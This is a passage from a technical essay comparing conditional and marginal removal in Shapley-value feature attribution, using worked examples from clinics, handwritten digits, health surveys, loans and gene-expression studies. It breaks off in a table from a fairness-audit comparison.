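Another argument for conditioning is that marginal removal runs the model on unrealistic inputs. If we keep a positive first test and draw the second at random, half of the inputs have conflicting results, compared with 10% of real patients. When features depend on each other more strongly, some of the combinations may never occur in real data. Frye and colleagues call conditional removal "on-manifold" and marginal removal "off-manifold", after the *data manifold*, the region of feature combinations that the data actually occupy. Their example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Marginal removal keeps some pixels of one digit and fills in the rest from another, which produces highly unrealistic images, and nothing in training controls what a model outputs for them.

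Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this problem for permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time. They note that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1 and the ninth a weight of 1.2. The first two had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. With linear regression, the permutation test ranked the features by their weights, and Hooker and Mentch prove that for such models the correlation does not affect the expected score. With random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above the other features with a weight of 1, and often above the ninth as well. When all ten features were independent,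 all three kinds of model gave the correct order, so the distortion required both dependent features and a flexible model.

A second simulation showed how this arises in random forests. The outcome depended only on x_1, while x_2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x_1. Where there were data, the forests' predictions followed x_1 and hardly changed with x_2. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, a decision tree has no nearby data. It returns an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on where its splits fall, so predictions there change with x_2. Shuffling x_2 moves many points into those corners, which makes x_2 look important. Neural networks failed in a different way, as 100 networks trained on such data disagreed more with one another the farther the inputs were from the data.

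Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Hooker and Mentch compare the scores with the function that generated the data, in which x_2 has no effect, and by that standard the permutation test describes the outcome badly. But it describes the forest correctly, because the forest's predictions do change with x_2 in the empty corners.

The alternatives they recommend include drawing the shuffled feature from its conditional distribution and retraining the model without the feature. These methods avoid the regions without data, but they don't recover the weights either. For a linear model, they score each feature in proportion to its squared weight times the variance it has left once the other features are known. If two features have a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of each one's variance is left, so both rank below an independent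 feature with the same weight. Judged by the weights, that is too low, whereas ordinary permutation ranked the pair too high in this simulation.

Hooker and Mentch also compared the rankings on real data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Nobody knows the true ranking for these data, so the comparison shows only that the choice of method matters outside simulations.

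The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), describes the extra work needed in practice in its subtitle: variable importance "requires at least one more model". Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) still raise the objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, where they call the unrestricted method flawed because of extrapolation errors and propose conditional replacements.

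### Do off-manifold inputs produce wrong explanations?

Frye and colleagues tested marginal Shapley values on data where the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual points, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. The explanation for an outlier should therefore give the five largest scores to the first five features. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often at every noise level.

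They drew from the true distributions, so errors in estimating them can't account for the difference. Marginal removal mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, so it creates new outliers even after the five odd features are gone. But the task suits conditional removal unusually well, because only a broken correlation makes a point an outlier, and marginal removal itself breaks correlations.

Another of their examples involves illness severity, treatment intensity and death. Frye and colleagues make half of the patients severely ill, and 90% of patients receive the treatment that matches their severity. These are the chances of death, which the model has learned exactly:

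| | Light treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Severe illness | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Shapley values divide the model's accuracy between the two features, where accuracy is the average probability the model gives to what actually happened. Accuracy is 0.694 with both features and 0.5 with neither. The Shapley value of treatment is 0.054 under conditional removal and −0.023 under marginal removal. The negative value would suggest that knowing the treatment makes the model less accurate. It arises because marginal removal combines a lightly treated patient with a severity drawn from all patients, and so predicts death with probability 0.55, but only 27% of lightly treated patients die, since most of them are mildly ill.

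If the scores are meant to divide up accuracy, the negative value is misleading, as Frye and colleagues argue. But the conditional figures would mislead someone who wants to know how the model responds to treatment. With only the treatment kept, the conditional estimate of the risk of death is 0.27 for light treatment and 0.73 for intensive treatment, although the model lowers its estimate when treatment becomes more intensive. The marginal estimate correctly falls, from 0.55 for light treatment to 0.45 for intensive treatment.

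The same pattern appeared in the abalone data, where a neural network used eight measurements to predict whether an animal was older than the median age. Four of the measurements are weights and three are lengths, so they are closely related. One feature received a large negative score under marginal removal, while the conditional scores stayed positive.

Frye and colleagues explained a network that classified the digits with 98% accuracy. The conditional maps clearly showed the strokes and some important blank areas, while the marginal maps were fainter and more spread out. Under marginal removal, pixels contributed mainly when nearly all the others were already in place, because the network could classify a spliced image only if few of its pixels came from another image. The conditional maps are easier to read, but there is no correct map to compare them with. A faint marginal map may accurately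 describe a network that cannot classify spliced images.

Conditional scores depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same scores. Marginal scores also depend on the model's outputs for other inputs, and changing those outputs can make a model appear to ignore a sensitive feature, such as sex, while it treats real people much as before.

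### An estimate or a mechanism?

The consistency theorem assumes that f estimates Y and that an explanation should report the estimate the same estimator would produce from less information. Someone checking whether a program reads a certain field, or what it would return if that field changed, is asking a different question. The clinic's function could also be a billing rule that charges for a follow-up visit when both tests are positive. It would then not estimate anything, so an output of 0.5 with the second test removed would not contradict anyone's beliefs.

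Even when a model does estimate a probability, consistency doesn't make its predictions correct, as Covert and colleagues point out. The doctor's 0.9 follows from the model's outputs, so if those are wrong, her estimate is too. Covert and colleagues also accept that conditional removal can credit features the model doesn't use, and that people who want to know how a model calculates its predictions may prefer other rules.

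Suppose the clinic's two tests always agreed, with half of the patients positive on both. One model returns the first test's result, another returns the second's, and a third returns 1 only if both are positive. All three give every patient the same output, so for a positive patient conditional removal gives each test a score of 0.25 in all three models. Marginal removal gives the two tests scores of (0.5, 0) in the first model, (0, 0.5) in the second and (0.25, 0.25) in the third. Someone who cares only about the outputs for current patients can treat the three models as the same, but someone who has to maintain the software needs to tell them apart.

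The difference could also matter to patients later, because the three models would start giving different answers if a supplier changed one of the test kits and the results began to conflict. A model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is a fact about the model, and training data don't determine which inputs it will meet after deployment. "Off-manifold" also covers inputs that differ widely in how likely they are. Pregnant men and spliced digits are almost impossible, but 1,000 of every 10,000 patients in the original clinic have conflicting tests.

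This reply gives a reason to study unusual inputs, but marginal removal is a crude way to do it. Frye and colleagues object that splicing is not a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs. In the clinic, splicing produces conflicting tests half the time. That rate comes from shuffling the current patients and is unrelated to how often a new kit would fail. The Shapley value then averages the outputs for conflicting tests with those for ordinary ones. A clinic worried about faulty kits would learn more by running its model on (1,0) and (0,1) directly.

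## Why might removal mean intervening on the inputs?

If a technician at the clinic looks up a patient and finds a positive first test, there is a 90% chance that the second test is also positive. If she instead opens a random patient's record and types a positive result into the first field, the second field doesn't change, so it holds a positive result half the time. Conditional removal corresponds to looking up a result, and marginal removal corresponds to typing one in. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a program should use marginal removal.

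### Observing a value and setting it

In Pearl's notation, E[Y | X_1 = x_1] is the average of Y among cases where X_1 happens to equal x_1, and E[Y | do(X_1 = x_1)] is the average if somebody sets X_1 to x_1 in every case.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hidden cause Z that influences three variables, X_1, X_2 and X_3, which together influence Y. Anyone who observes X_1 gets a clue about Z, and so about X_2 and X_3. The observed average therefore mixes the effect of X_1 with the effects of the other two. Setting X_1 gives no such clue, and the result is

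E[Y | do(X_1 = x_1)] = Σ over x_2, x_3 of E[Y | x_1, x_2, x_3] · p(x_2, x_3).

The interventional average uses p(x_2, x_3), whereas the observational average uses p(x_2, x_3 | x_1). Pearl's backdoor criterion justifies the interventional formula because adjusting for X_2 and X_3 blocks every non-causal path from X_1 to Y, so we don't need to measure Z. Setting X_1 breaks its relation to X_2 and X_3 but leaves their relation to each other intact, so the formula uses their joint distribution.

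### Setting the values fed to a program

In the world outside the computer, changing one feature may well change another. Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by separating an object's real features, which we can write as X̃_1, …, X̃_d, from the values X_1, …, X_d that someone feeds to the program. Y is now the program's output rather than a fact about the patient. The argument then takes four steps:

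1. In ordinary use, each fed value copies the real feature (X_j = X̃_j), and the program computes Y = f(X_1, …, X_d).
2. To keep only the features in S, we overwrite their fed values with x_S in every case. This cuts the link between these inputs and the real features they used to copy.
3. The other inputs go on copying their real features. Overwriting a field doesn't change the patient, so X_R has the same joint distribution as before.
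4. We run f on the altered inputs and average the outputs.

The result is marginal removal:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Causal relations among the real features don't affect what happens when we intervene on a model's inputs, because they operate before anyone feeds values to the program. Suppose a hospital model reads illness severity and treatment. Typing "severe" into a mildly ill patient's record doesn't change the treatment field, whether doctors choose treatments by severity, treatment affects severity, or a third factor affects both. We only need to assume that the inputs determine the output. Making the patient *actually* more ill is a different intervention. It could change the treatment, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that most explanation methods ignore such effects.

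The argument assumes that no input affects another. If a program calculates body mass index from the weight field and passes both to the model, changing that field changes two of the model's inputs. We can still overwrite the weight the model receives and leave the index alone, but no user of the program could produce that combination.

The do-operator describes what happens when we set inputs, but it doesn't prove that an explanation has to be about setting them. Janzing and colleagues argue for setting them because they want to know how far each input is responsible for the difference between f(x) and the average output. If we start with the whole population and overwrite one input after another with this patient's values, the average output moves from E[f(X)] to f(x), and the change at each step measures the effect of one input. Someone who asks what each value reveals about the output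 has no reason to accept this procedure.

### The earlier work on input influence

Janzing and colleagues say that all their ideas are already present, at least implicitly, in a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. The paper introduces QII, a measure of how much each input influences an automated decision. Its example is a program that screens applicants for a moving company. The program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which of them the program uses matters legally, because the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

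An analyst finds that the program approves 20% of women. She replaces every woman's gender with a random value, and the number approved doesn't change. When she does the same with lifting ability, the number rises. She concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than gender does, even though gender predicts those decisions well.

The influence of input i on a quantity Q is

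Q(X) − Q(X with input i replaced by an independent draw).

Q can be one person's outcome, the approval rate of a group, or the gap between two groups. For a set of inputs, the definition draws the replacements together from their joint distribution, which is marginal removal. The Shapley value then divides the influence among the inputs. Covert and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, list QII under the product of marginals, but that label doesn't fit the published formula for sets.

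Datta and colleagues also trained four kinds of classifier on census data about income and on survey data about arrests, once with gender as an input and once without. Withholding gender often made little difference to the association between gender and the classifier's output. For logistic regression, the mutual information between them went from 0.045 to 0.043 on the income data and from 0.049 to 0.050 on the arrest data. QII fell to zero in every case, as its definition guarantees. For logistic regression, it had been 0.036 on the income data and 0.135 on the arrest data. Since the association often survived without gender as an input, association alone can't show whether a classifier uses gender.

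### A feature that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues' main example is in effect the clinic whose two tests always agree and are positive half the time. The model returns the first test's result, f(x_1, x_2) = x_1. The table shows where the scores at (1,1) come from.

| Removal | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
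| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rules disagree only about v({2}). If we *observe* that the second feature is 1, we know that the first is too, so the expected output is 1. If we *set* the second feature to 1, the first is still 1 only half the time. For conditional removal, the second feature's score is

φ_2 = ½ ( v({2}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1,2}) − v({1}) ) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

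So the model never uses the second feature, and conditional removal gives it half of the credit.

This only appears to contradict the Dummy axiom, one of the axioms behind the Shapley value, under which a player who never contributes gets nothing. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* had already pointed out that a feature can be a dummy in one of the functions f and v without being a dummy in the other. Shapley's theorem is about v, and a feature is a dummy in v if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. Under conditional removal, v({2}) is 1 and v(∅) is 0.5, so the second feature is not a dummy in v and can get a nonzero score. Janzing and colleagues accept this but reply that we care about whether the axiom holds for f.

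With marginal removal, a feature that f ignores is always a dummy in v. If f ignores feature i, its output is the same whether that input holds the observed value or a random one, so v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) average the same outputs and are equal. Conditional removal doesn't guarantee this, because adding x_i to the kept values also changes the distribution of the remaining features, which can change v.

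*The Explanation Game* (2019) reworks the moving-company example with a program that hires men and ignores lifting ability. SHAP gives sex and lifting ability equal credit. Marginal removal would give lifting ability no credit, so the equal split comes from conditioning. A company could cite such an explanation as evidence that it hires for strength.

The Dummy axiom also has support outside the Shapley literature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) calls it a very desirable trait of any attribution method and proves that LIME's method for tables satisfies it, under some assumptions about the model. But LIME's replacements can reveal the values they replace, so a method can satisfy the axiom without properly removing features.

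Sundararajan and Najmi call a feature a dummy in f if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features, including combinations that never occur. In the example above, x_1 and x_2 are equal in all the data, so the claim that f depends on only one of them is entirely about its outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). Anyone who applies the Dummy axiom to f therefore accepts that its outputs on off-manifold inputs matter to the explanation.

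### Further problems with conditional scores

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional scores could mislead an audit. Even if a model doesn't use a feature it is forbidden to use, the scores may suggest that it does. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. It had nonzero coefficients for only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and a blood measurement. Conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven as well.

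Some of that credit may come from how the conditional expectation was estimated rather than from correlation. The estimate averaged the model's output over patients whose kept values exactly matched those of the patient being explained. If each of a patient's ten values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score, even one that is pure noise. Accepting near matches instead changed the scores.

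Another of their examples doesn't depend on estimation. Let f = 100x + y, and let the points (x, y) = (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) be equally common. Raising y always raises the output, but under conditional removal the score of y falls from 16.1 at (1,0) to −7.9 at (1,1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output. The scores correctly reflect what can be inferred from y, but a reader could easily take them to mean that raising y lowers the model's output. Under marginal removal, the score of y rises from −0.67 at (1,0) to 0.33 at (1,1).

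Their claim that conditional removal also violates Linearity is less convincing. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sums of the separate scores. In their example, x is usually 1 and y is equally often 1 or 2, but the input being explained is a very rare one, (5,5). They score the model y² with y as its only feature, so y gets 22.5, and the model x with x as its only feature, so y gets no score. They then score y² + x with both features, and y gets 13.25. But if we include both features every time, y gets 11.25 for the model y² and 2 for the model x, which add up to 13.25. Conditional scores are linear as long as the list of features stays the same, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. The example shows instead that the scores depend on which features are listed, even when the model doesn't use the added feature.

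### One baseline or many

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend baseline removal and call the resulting scores Baseline Shapley. They prove that, subject to some technical conditions, this is the only method that satisfies five axioms for a problem consisting of a model, an input and a baseline. Three of the axioms are Dummy, Linearity and Symmetry. Affine Scale Invariance requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not affect the scores. Under Demand Monotonicity, if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Conditional removal violated this axiom in the example with 100x + y.

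The proof turns the explanation into a cost-sharing problem. It rescales the features so that the baseline is zero and no feature of the input is negative. It then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, and applies a known uniqueness theorem to each. The axioms here apply to f, which fixes the gap in earlier appeals to Shapley's theorem. However, the proof takes the baseline as given and leaves out the data distribution, so it doesn't establish whether an explanation ought to use the distribution.

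Users can also choose the comparison by choosing the baseline. For someone who was refused a loan, an analyst can use a baseline that has the applicant's own age and differs only in things the applicant could change, such as a high school diploma, so age gets a score of zero. In Datta and colleagues' framework, we can similarly ask why person A got a different decision from person B by using B's values as the replacements. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that users have to choose the baseline and keep it in mind when they read the scores. Where no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over random ones, which is marginal removal.

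Baseline removal also sets inputs, so the causal argument gives no reason to prefer marginal removal over it. Marginal removal is preferable when the goal is to explain how an output differs from the average output rather than from the output at a chosen reference.

Averaging over baselines preserves Dummy, Linearity and Demand Monotonicity, but Sundararajan and Najmi object that it can break Symmetry. In their example, f = x_1 + x_2 and the features are independent. The first is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and the second is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. At (2,2) the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the two features have the same value and play the same role in the model. Conditional removal gives the same scores because the features are independent.

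Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a fault. The scores explain why the output differs from its average, and a feature's value contributes more to that difference the further it is from its own average, and nothing if it equals that average. They add that the scores still satisfy Symmetry with respect to the set function, which isn't symmetric in the two features here because keeping one gives a different average output from keeping the other.

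This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the appeal to axioms.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal by saying that Symmetry holds for the value function v and needn't hold for the model f. A defender of conditional removal can say the same about Dummy. To accept one defence and reject the other, we need a view about what the scores are for, and the axioms don't include one.

### Experiments with linear models

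Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α_0 + Σ α_j x_j, because there they could write down what they took to be the right answer. The difference from the average output is

f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σ over j of α_j ( x_j − E[X_j] ),

so they took α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, as the true contribution of feature j.

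They started with correlated, normally distributed features. In each of 1,000 runs with three features, they set one coefficient to zero and drew the other coefficients, the correlations and the input at random. With ten features, they set three coefficients to zero. They then used real measurements from smartphones that people carried during daily activities, a dataset with 561 features and 10,299 samples. In each of another 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They computed marginal scores with the SHAP package and conditional scores with the method of Aas and colleagues. They present the errors as histograms, without summary statistics, and conclude that marginal removal is the better choice.

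The experiments could hardly have come out differently. For a linear model under marginal removal, adding feature j to any set S changes v by

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = α_j ( x_j − E[X_j] ).

The change is the same for every S, so it is also the Shapley value, and the "true contribution" is therefore the marginal score by definition. This means the errors for marginal removal measure only sampling and computation error, while those for conditional removal measure how far the two definitions differ. Janzing and colleagues note that the marginal results were most precise for features with zero coefficients. This is also expected, because replacing an input that the model ignores doesn't change the output, whichever samples are used.

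### Unused but informative

Defenders of conditional removal reply that a feature can be informative about a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. In the example with two equal features, either one is enough to predict the output perfectly. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) interprets the Symmetry axiom as requiring equal credit for features that are "identically informative" about the prediction, so each feature should get 0.25. The Dummy axiom for f requires 0.5 for the feature the model uses and 0 for the other. No method can satisfy both requirements, so we have to reject one of these interpretations of the axioms.

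*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) changes the Dummy axiom instead. Its version requires a score of zero only if neither the model's output nor the data density changes with the feature. In the example, the probability drops from 0.5 at (1,1) to zero at (1,0), so the second feature may receive credit. But this version is weak, because a feature that is unrelated to everything else still changes the density if it is 1 more often than 0, so the axiom doesn't guarantee it a score of zero either.

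Scientists may want correlated features to share credit. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the example of genes that are active together. A biologist may want to know which genes carry the signal and care little about which one a model happened to use.

Chen and colleagues make a similar point about bias. They trained a linear model on health survey data with four features, including waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, marginal removal gave it no credit, while conditional removal gave it some and shrank the other features' scores. If the excluded feature were a sensitive one, its conditional score could reveal that the model relied on it indirectly.

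Conditional removal can detect proxies, which is an advantage over a score that is zero by definition, but marginal removal can detect them too if we apply it to the right quantity. Datta and colleagues measured how each input affected the gap between men's and women's outcomes in their income classifier, and found that marital status had more influence on the gap than sex did. That result identifies the input responsible, whereas a conditional score for sex would show only that some relation exists.

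### An attempt to settle the dispute

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, tries to end the disagreement by showing that conditional removal is unsound from a causal point of view. He considers two features and uses earlier results on Shapley values that respect a known causal order. If feature 1 influences feature 2, the scores are

φ_1 = v({1}) − v(∅) and φ_2 = v({1,2}) − v({1}),

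where v is the conditional value function. If the influence runs the other way, they are

φ_1 = v({1,2}) − v({2}) and φ_2 = v({2}) − v(∅).

Averaging each of these two pairs gives the ordinary conditional Shapley values. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats each feature as a cause of the other and averages the two effects, even when neither feature influences the other and they only share a cause. He calls this mistaking correlation for causation.

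He also works out a linear model with coefficients β_1 and β_2, for features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

φ_1 = β_1 x_1 + (ρ/2)( β_2 x_1 − β_1 x_2 ).

If the model ignores feature 1, so that β_1 = 0, feature 1's score is still ρβ_2x_1/2. With a correlation of 0.9, β_2 = 1 and both features equal to 1, the unused feature gets 0.45 and the used one gets 0.55. Like Janzing and colleagues, Rozenfeld recognises that this result doesn't contradict the Dummy axiom for v.

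Rozenfeld's algebra is right, but it proves less than he claims. Every Shapley value for two features, including the marginal one, is an average over two orders. The orders become causal claims only if we read v({1}) as the effect of *setting* feature 1. If v({1}) is instead the best estimate after *learning* feature 1, the orders are two sequences in which a person might learn the facts, and both are possible. So Rozenfeld gives a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects. To show that they are unsound for any purpose, he needs his further premise that explainability is ultimately about causality, which the other side disputes. He also extends the conclusion from two features to any number without a derivation.

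Rozenfeld concedes that marginal removal can force a model to extrapolate, such as to a driver under 16 with a licence. He regards this as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and leaves possible remedies to a later paper.

Both definitions remain in use. Janzing and colleagues report that the SHAP package changed its algorithm for trees in line with their view, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) adopts their definition under the name "interventional SHAP". *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional version as standard and doesn't consider the marginal one.

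## Does the right choice depend on the question being asked?

Chen and colleagues think the answer to this dispute depends on what the user wants to learn. In their view, someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves should use marginal removal, because its scores are *true to the model*, meaning that only inputs the model's function uses receive credit. Someone who wants to use a model to learn about the world should use conditional removal, because its scores are *true to the data*, meaning that features also receive credit for what they reveal about other features. They were partly replying to a paper that had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same dispute.

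### Kumar and colleagues' objection

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". Conditional removal needs a separate distribution for each of the 2^d sets of kept features, so someone has to model relationships that the original model may never have learned. Marginal removal avoids this but produces unrealistic inputs. For example, if a model's third input is the product of its first two, keeping the first two and drawing the third at random almost always gives a value that isn't their product.

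Conditional scores also depend on which features we list, a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. In the clinic, each test gets 0.275 at (1,1). Suppose the software stores the second test's result in two fields and we explain all three fields. The first test's score falls to 0.217 and the two copies get 0.167 each, although the output is the same for every patient. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could differ in this way if only one lists a feature that perfectly tracks a sensitive one.

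Marginal removal avoids the problem only if the model ignores the extra field. A model that checks that all three fields are positive also gives every patient the same output as before, but its marginal scores are 0.2 for the first test and 0.175 for each copy.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a flaw if each answers a different question. The two positions overlap, since Kumar and colleagues also recommend starting from specific uses. But some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply whichever value function we choose. Suppose f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a standard normal variable and the only feature. With no other features to condition on, both value functions give the same score. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so her score is +2. She might conclude that raising x further would increase her output, but it would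 decrease it, because 2 is the maximum.

### How correlation moves credit

Chen and colleagues study the choice in linear models. For f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 at the input (1,1,1), with standard normal features, each marginal score is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. The scores are therefore 1, 2 and 3, regardless of how the features are correlated.

For the conditional scores, let x_2 and x_3 have correlation r, and let x_1 be independent of both. The first feature reveals nothing about the others and gets 1 under both rules, so we can leave it out. If we know only that x_2 = 1, the expected value of x_3 is r, and the same holds the other way round. This gives

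v(∅) = 0, v({2}) = 2 + 3r, v({3}) = 3 + 2r, v({2,3}) = 5,

and therefore

φ_2 = ½(2 + 3r) + ½(5 − 3 − 2r) = 2 + r/2,

φ_3 = ½(3 + 2r) + ½(5 − 2 − 3r) = 3 − r/2.

With a correlation of 0.5 the scores are 2.25 and 2.75, and with 0.9 they are 2.45 and 2.55. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5. In that limit the two features carry the same information, so they share the total of 5 equally, although their coefficients are 3 and 2.

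Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as correlation splitting the credit between correlated features. This happens at (1,1,1), but not at every input. The second feature's conditional score is 2x_2 + (r/2)(3x_2 − 2x_3). If x_2 = 1, x_3 = −1 and r = 0.5, the marginal scores are 2 and −3, and the conditional scores are 3.25 and −4.25, so conditioning moves the scores further apart. x_2 and x_3 differ by at least 2 in about one case in twenty.

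They suggest that future work could avoid the choice by rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which both rules give the same scores. In this example, with r = 0.9, we can write x_3 as 0.9x_2 plus a remainder unrelated to x_2. At (1,1,1), x_2 then gets 4.7 and the remainder gets 0.3. We can equally write x_2 as 0.9x_3 plus a remainder, and then x_3 gets 4.8 and the remainder gets 0.2. The conditional score for x_2, 2.45, is the average of the 4.7 that x_2 gets in the first version and the 0.2 that its remainder gets in the second. Independent factors therefore determine the scores only if we have some reason, such as a known causal order, to prefer one way of writing them.

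### Body mass index and mortality

The example in which body mass index gained credit without being an input used data from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Chen and colleagues took records of 25,535 people from 1999 to 2014 and trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. On new cases its AUC was 0.772, meaning it gave a randomly chosen person who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor 77% of the time.

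With only the four inputs listed, the conditional scores differed slightly from the marginal ones. Adding body mass index to the list lowered the other features' scores, and Kumar and colleagues object to this dependence on which features are listed.

Body mass index gets credit only for the information it carries about the four inputs. If it also affected mortality in a way those inputs don't capture, its score would not change, because the model's outputs would not change. "True to the data" therefore refers to the relations among the features, not to the relation between body mass index and death.

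Marginal scores can also mislead medical readers. In this model, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. The marginal score correctly reflects the sign of the blood pressure coefficient in a model that already includes age and two other features, but a doctor shouldn't use it to guide treatment.

### Changing a loan decision

Chen and colleagues used loans as their example of a case in which people care about the model itself, because an applicant who has been refused may want to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another, and recorded the drop in the predicted log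 odds of default, which are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The log odds fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

In a logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the features, so replacing feature j with its mean lowers them by β_j(x_j − μ_j), where β_j is the coefficient and μ_j the mean. This amount is the feature's marginal score. Replacing features in order from the largest marginal score to the smallest therefore lowers the log odds as much as any ranking can at every step.

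Ranking features by their conditional scores can put the less effective change first. Suppose the log odds are 2x_2 + 3x_3, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and an applicant has x_2 = 0.6 and x_3 = 0.5. Her marginal scores are 1.2 and 1.5, but her conditional scores are 1.56 and 1.14. The conditional scores rank x_2 first, even though setting x_2 to its mean of 0 lowers the log odds by only 1.2, while setting x_3 to 0 lowers them by 1.5.

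So the study illustrates what marginal scores mean in a linear model but is weak evidence that they help applicants. In other models, the score need not match the effect of the change. In the curved example above, replacing x = 1 with its mean lowers the output by 1, not by the 2 that the score suggests. Real applicants also can't set their features to the average one at a time, and the dataset includes age, which they can't change at all. Even a change that lowers the model's estimate of default need not make an applicant more likely to repay.

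### Finding the genes behind a drug response

In cancer biology, by contrast, researchers often fit a model to predict how cells respond to a drug, then look at which genes it relies on. They care about the genes and would accept a different model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They therefore knew which genes should rank highest.

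They fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking had. Both did better than a random order, in which the first 100 genes would include four of the 40 on average.

When several genes are closely correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the causal gene may be among those dropped. Marginal removal then gives the causal gene a score of zero. Conditional removal gives it a share of the credit, so it ranks above genes unrelated to anything the model uses. Conditional removal also raises genes that are merely correlated with a cause, so it isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, though on balance it did here.

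Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and so tends to spread weight across correlated genes. The Elastic Net's marginal scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the lasso's marginal scores and did about as well as its conditional scores. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

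This second result weakens the case for using conditional removal for scientific discovery. The researchers needed credit to spread across correlated genes, and they could get that by choosing a different model and explaining it with marginal removal. The simulation also suited both approaches, because a linear model can represent a response that is a sum of equally weighted genes.

Neither rule finds causes in general. *FADO* (2026) points out that the choice between the two matters for explaining a fitted model but doesn't identify the process that generated the data. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) tests this on a salary example with three inputs and a known mechanism. It uses as its standard causal removal, in which the kept features are set in the real world. Conditional removal matched causal removal for only four of the eight possible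 sets of kept features. A biologist deciding which gene to switch off needs causal evidence that neither kind of score provides.

### A fairness audit in which the choice made no difference

Both studies by Chen and colleagues found a clear gap between the rules, but a comparison in Ferrara's 2026 thesis found almost none. That comparison also appears in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, from January 2025, so it predates the thesis.

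The comparison concerns a way of auditing a model for equal treatment. The auditor calculates Shapley values for each person's prediction and trains a second model, the *inspector*, to guess the person's group from those values alone. If the inspector's AUC is above 0.5, which is chance level, the features contribute differently in the two groups. The table gives the inspector's AUC on four prediction tasks from US census data, for two of the racial categories, White and Other.

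| Task | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
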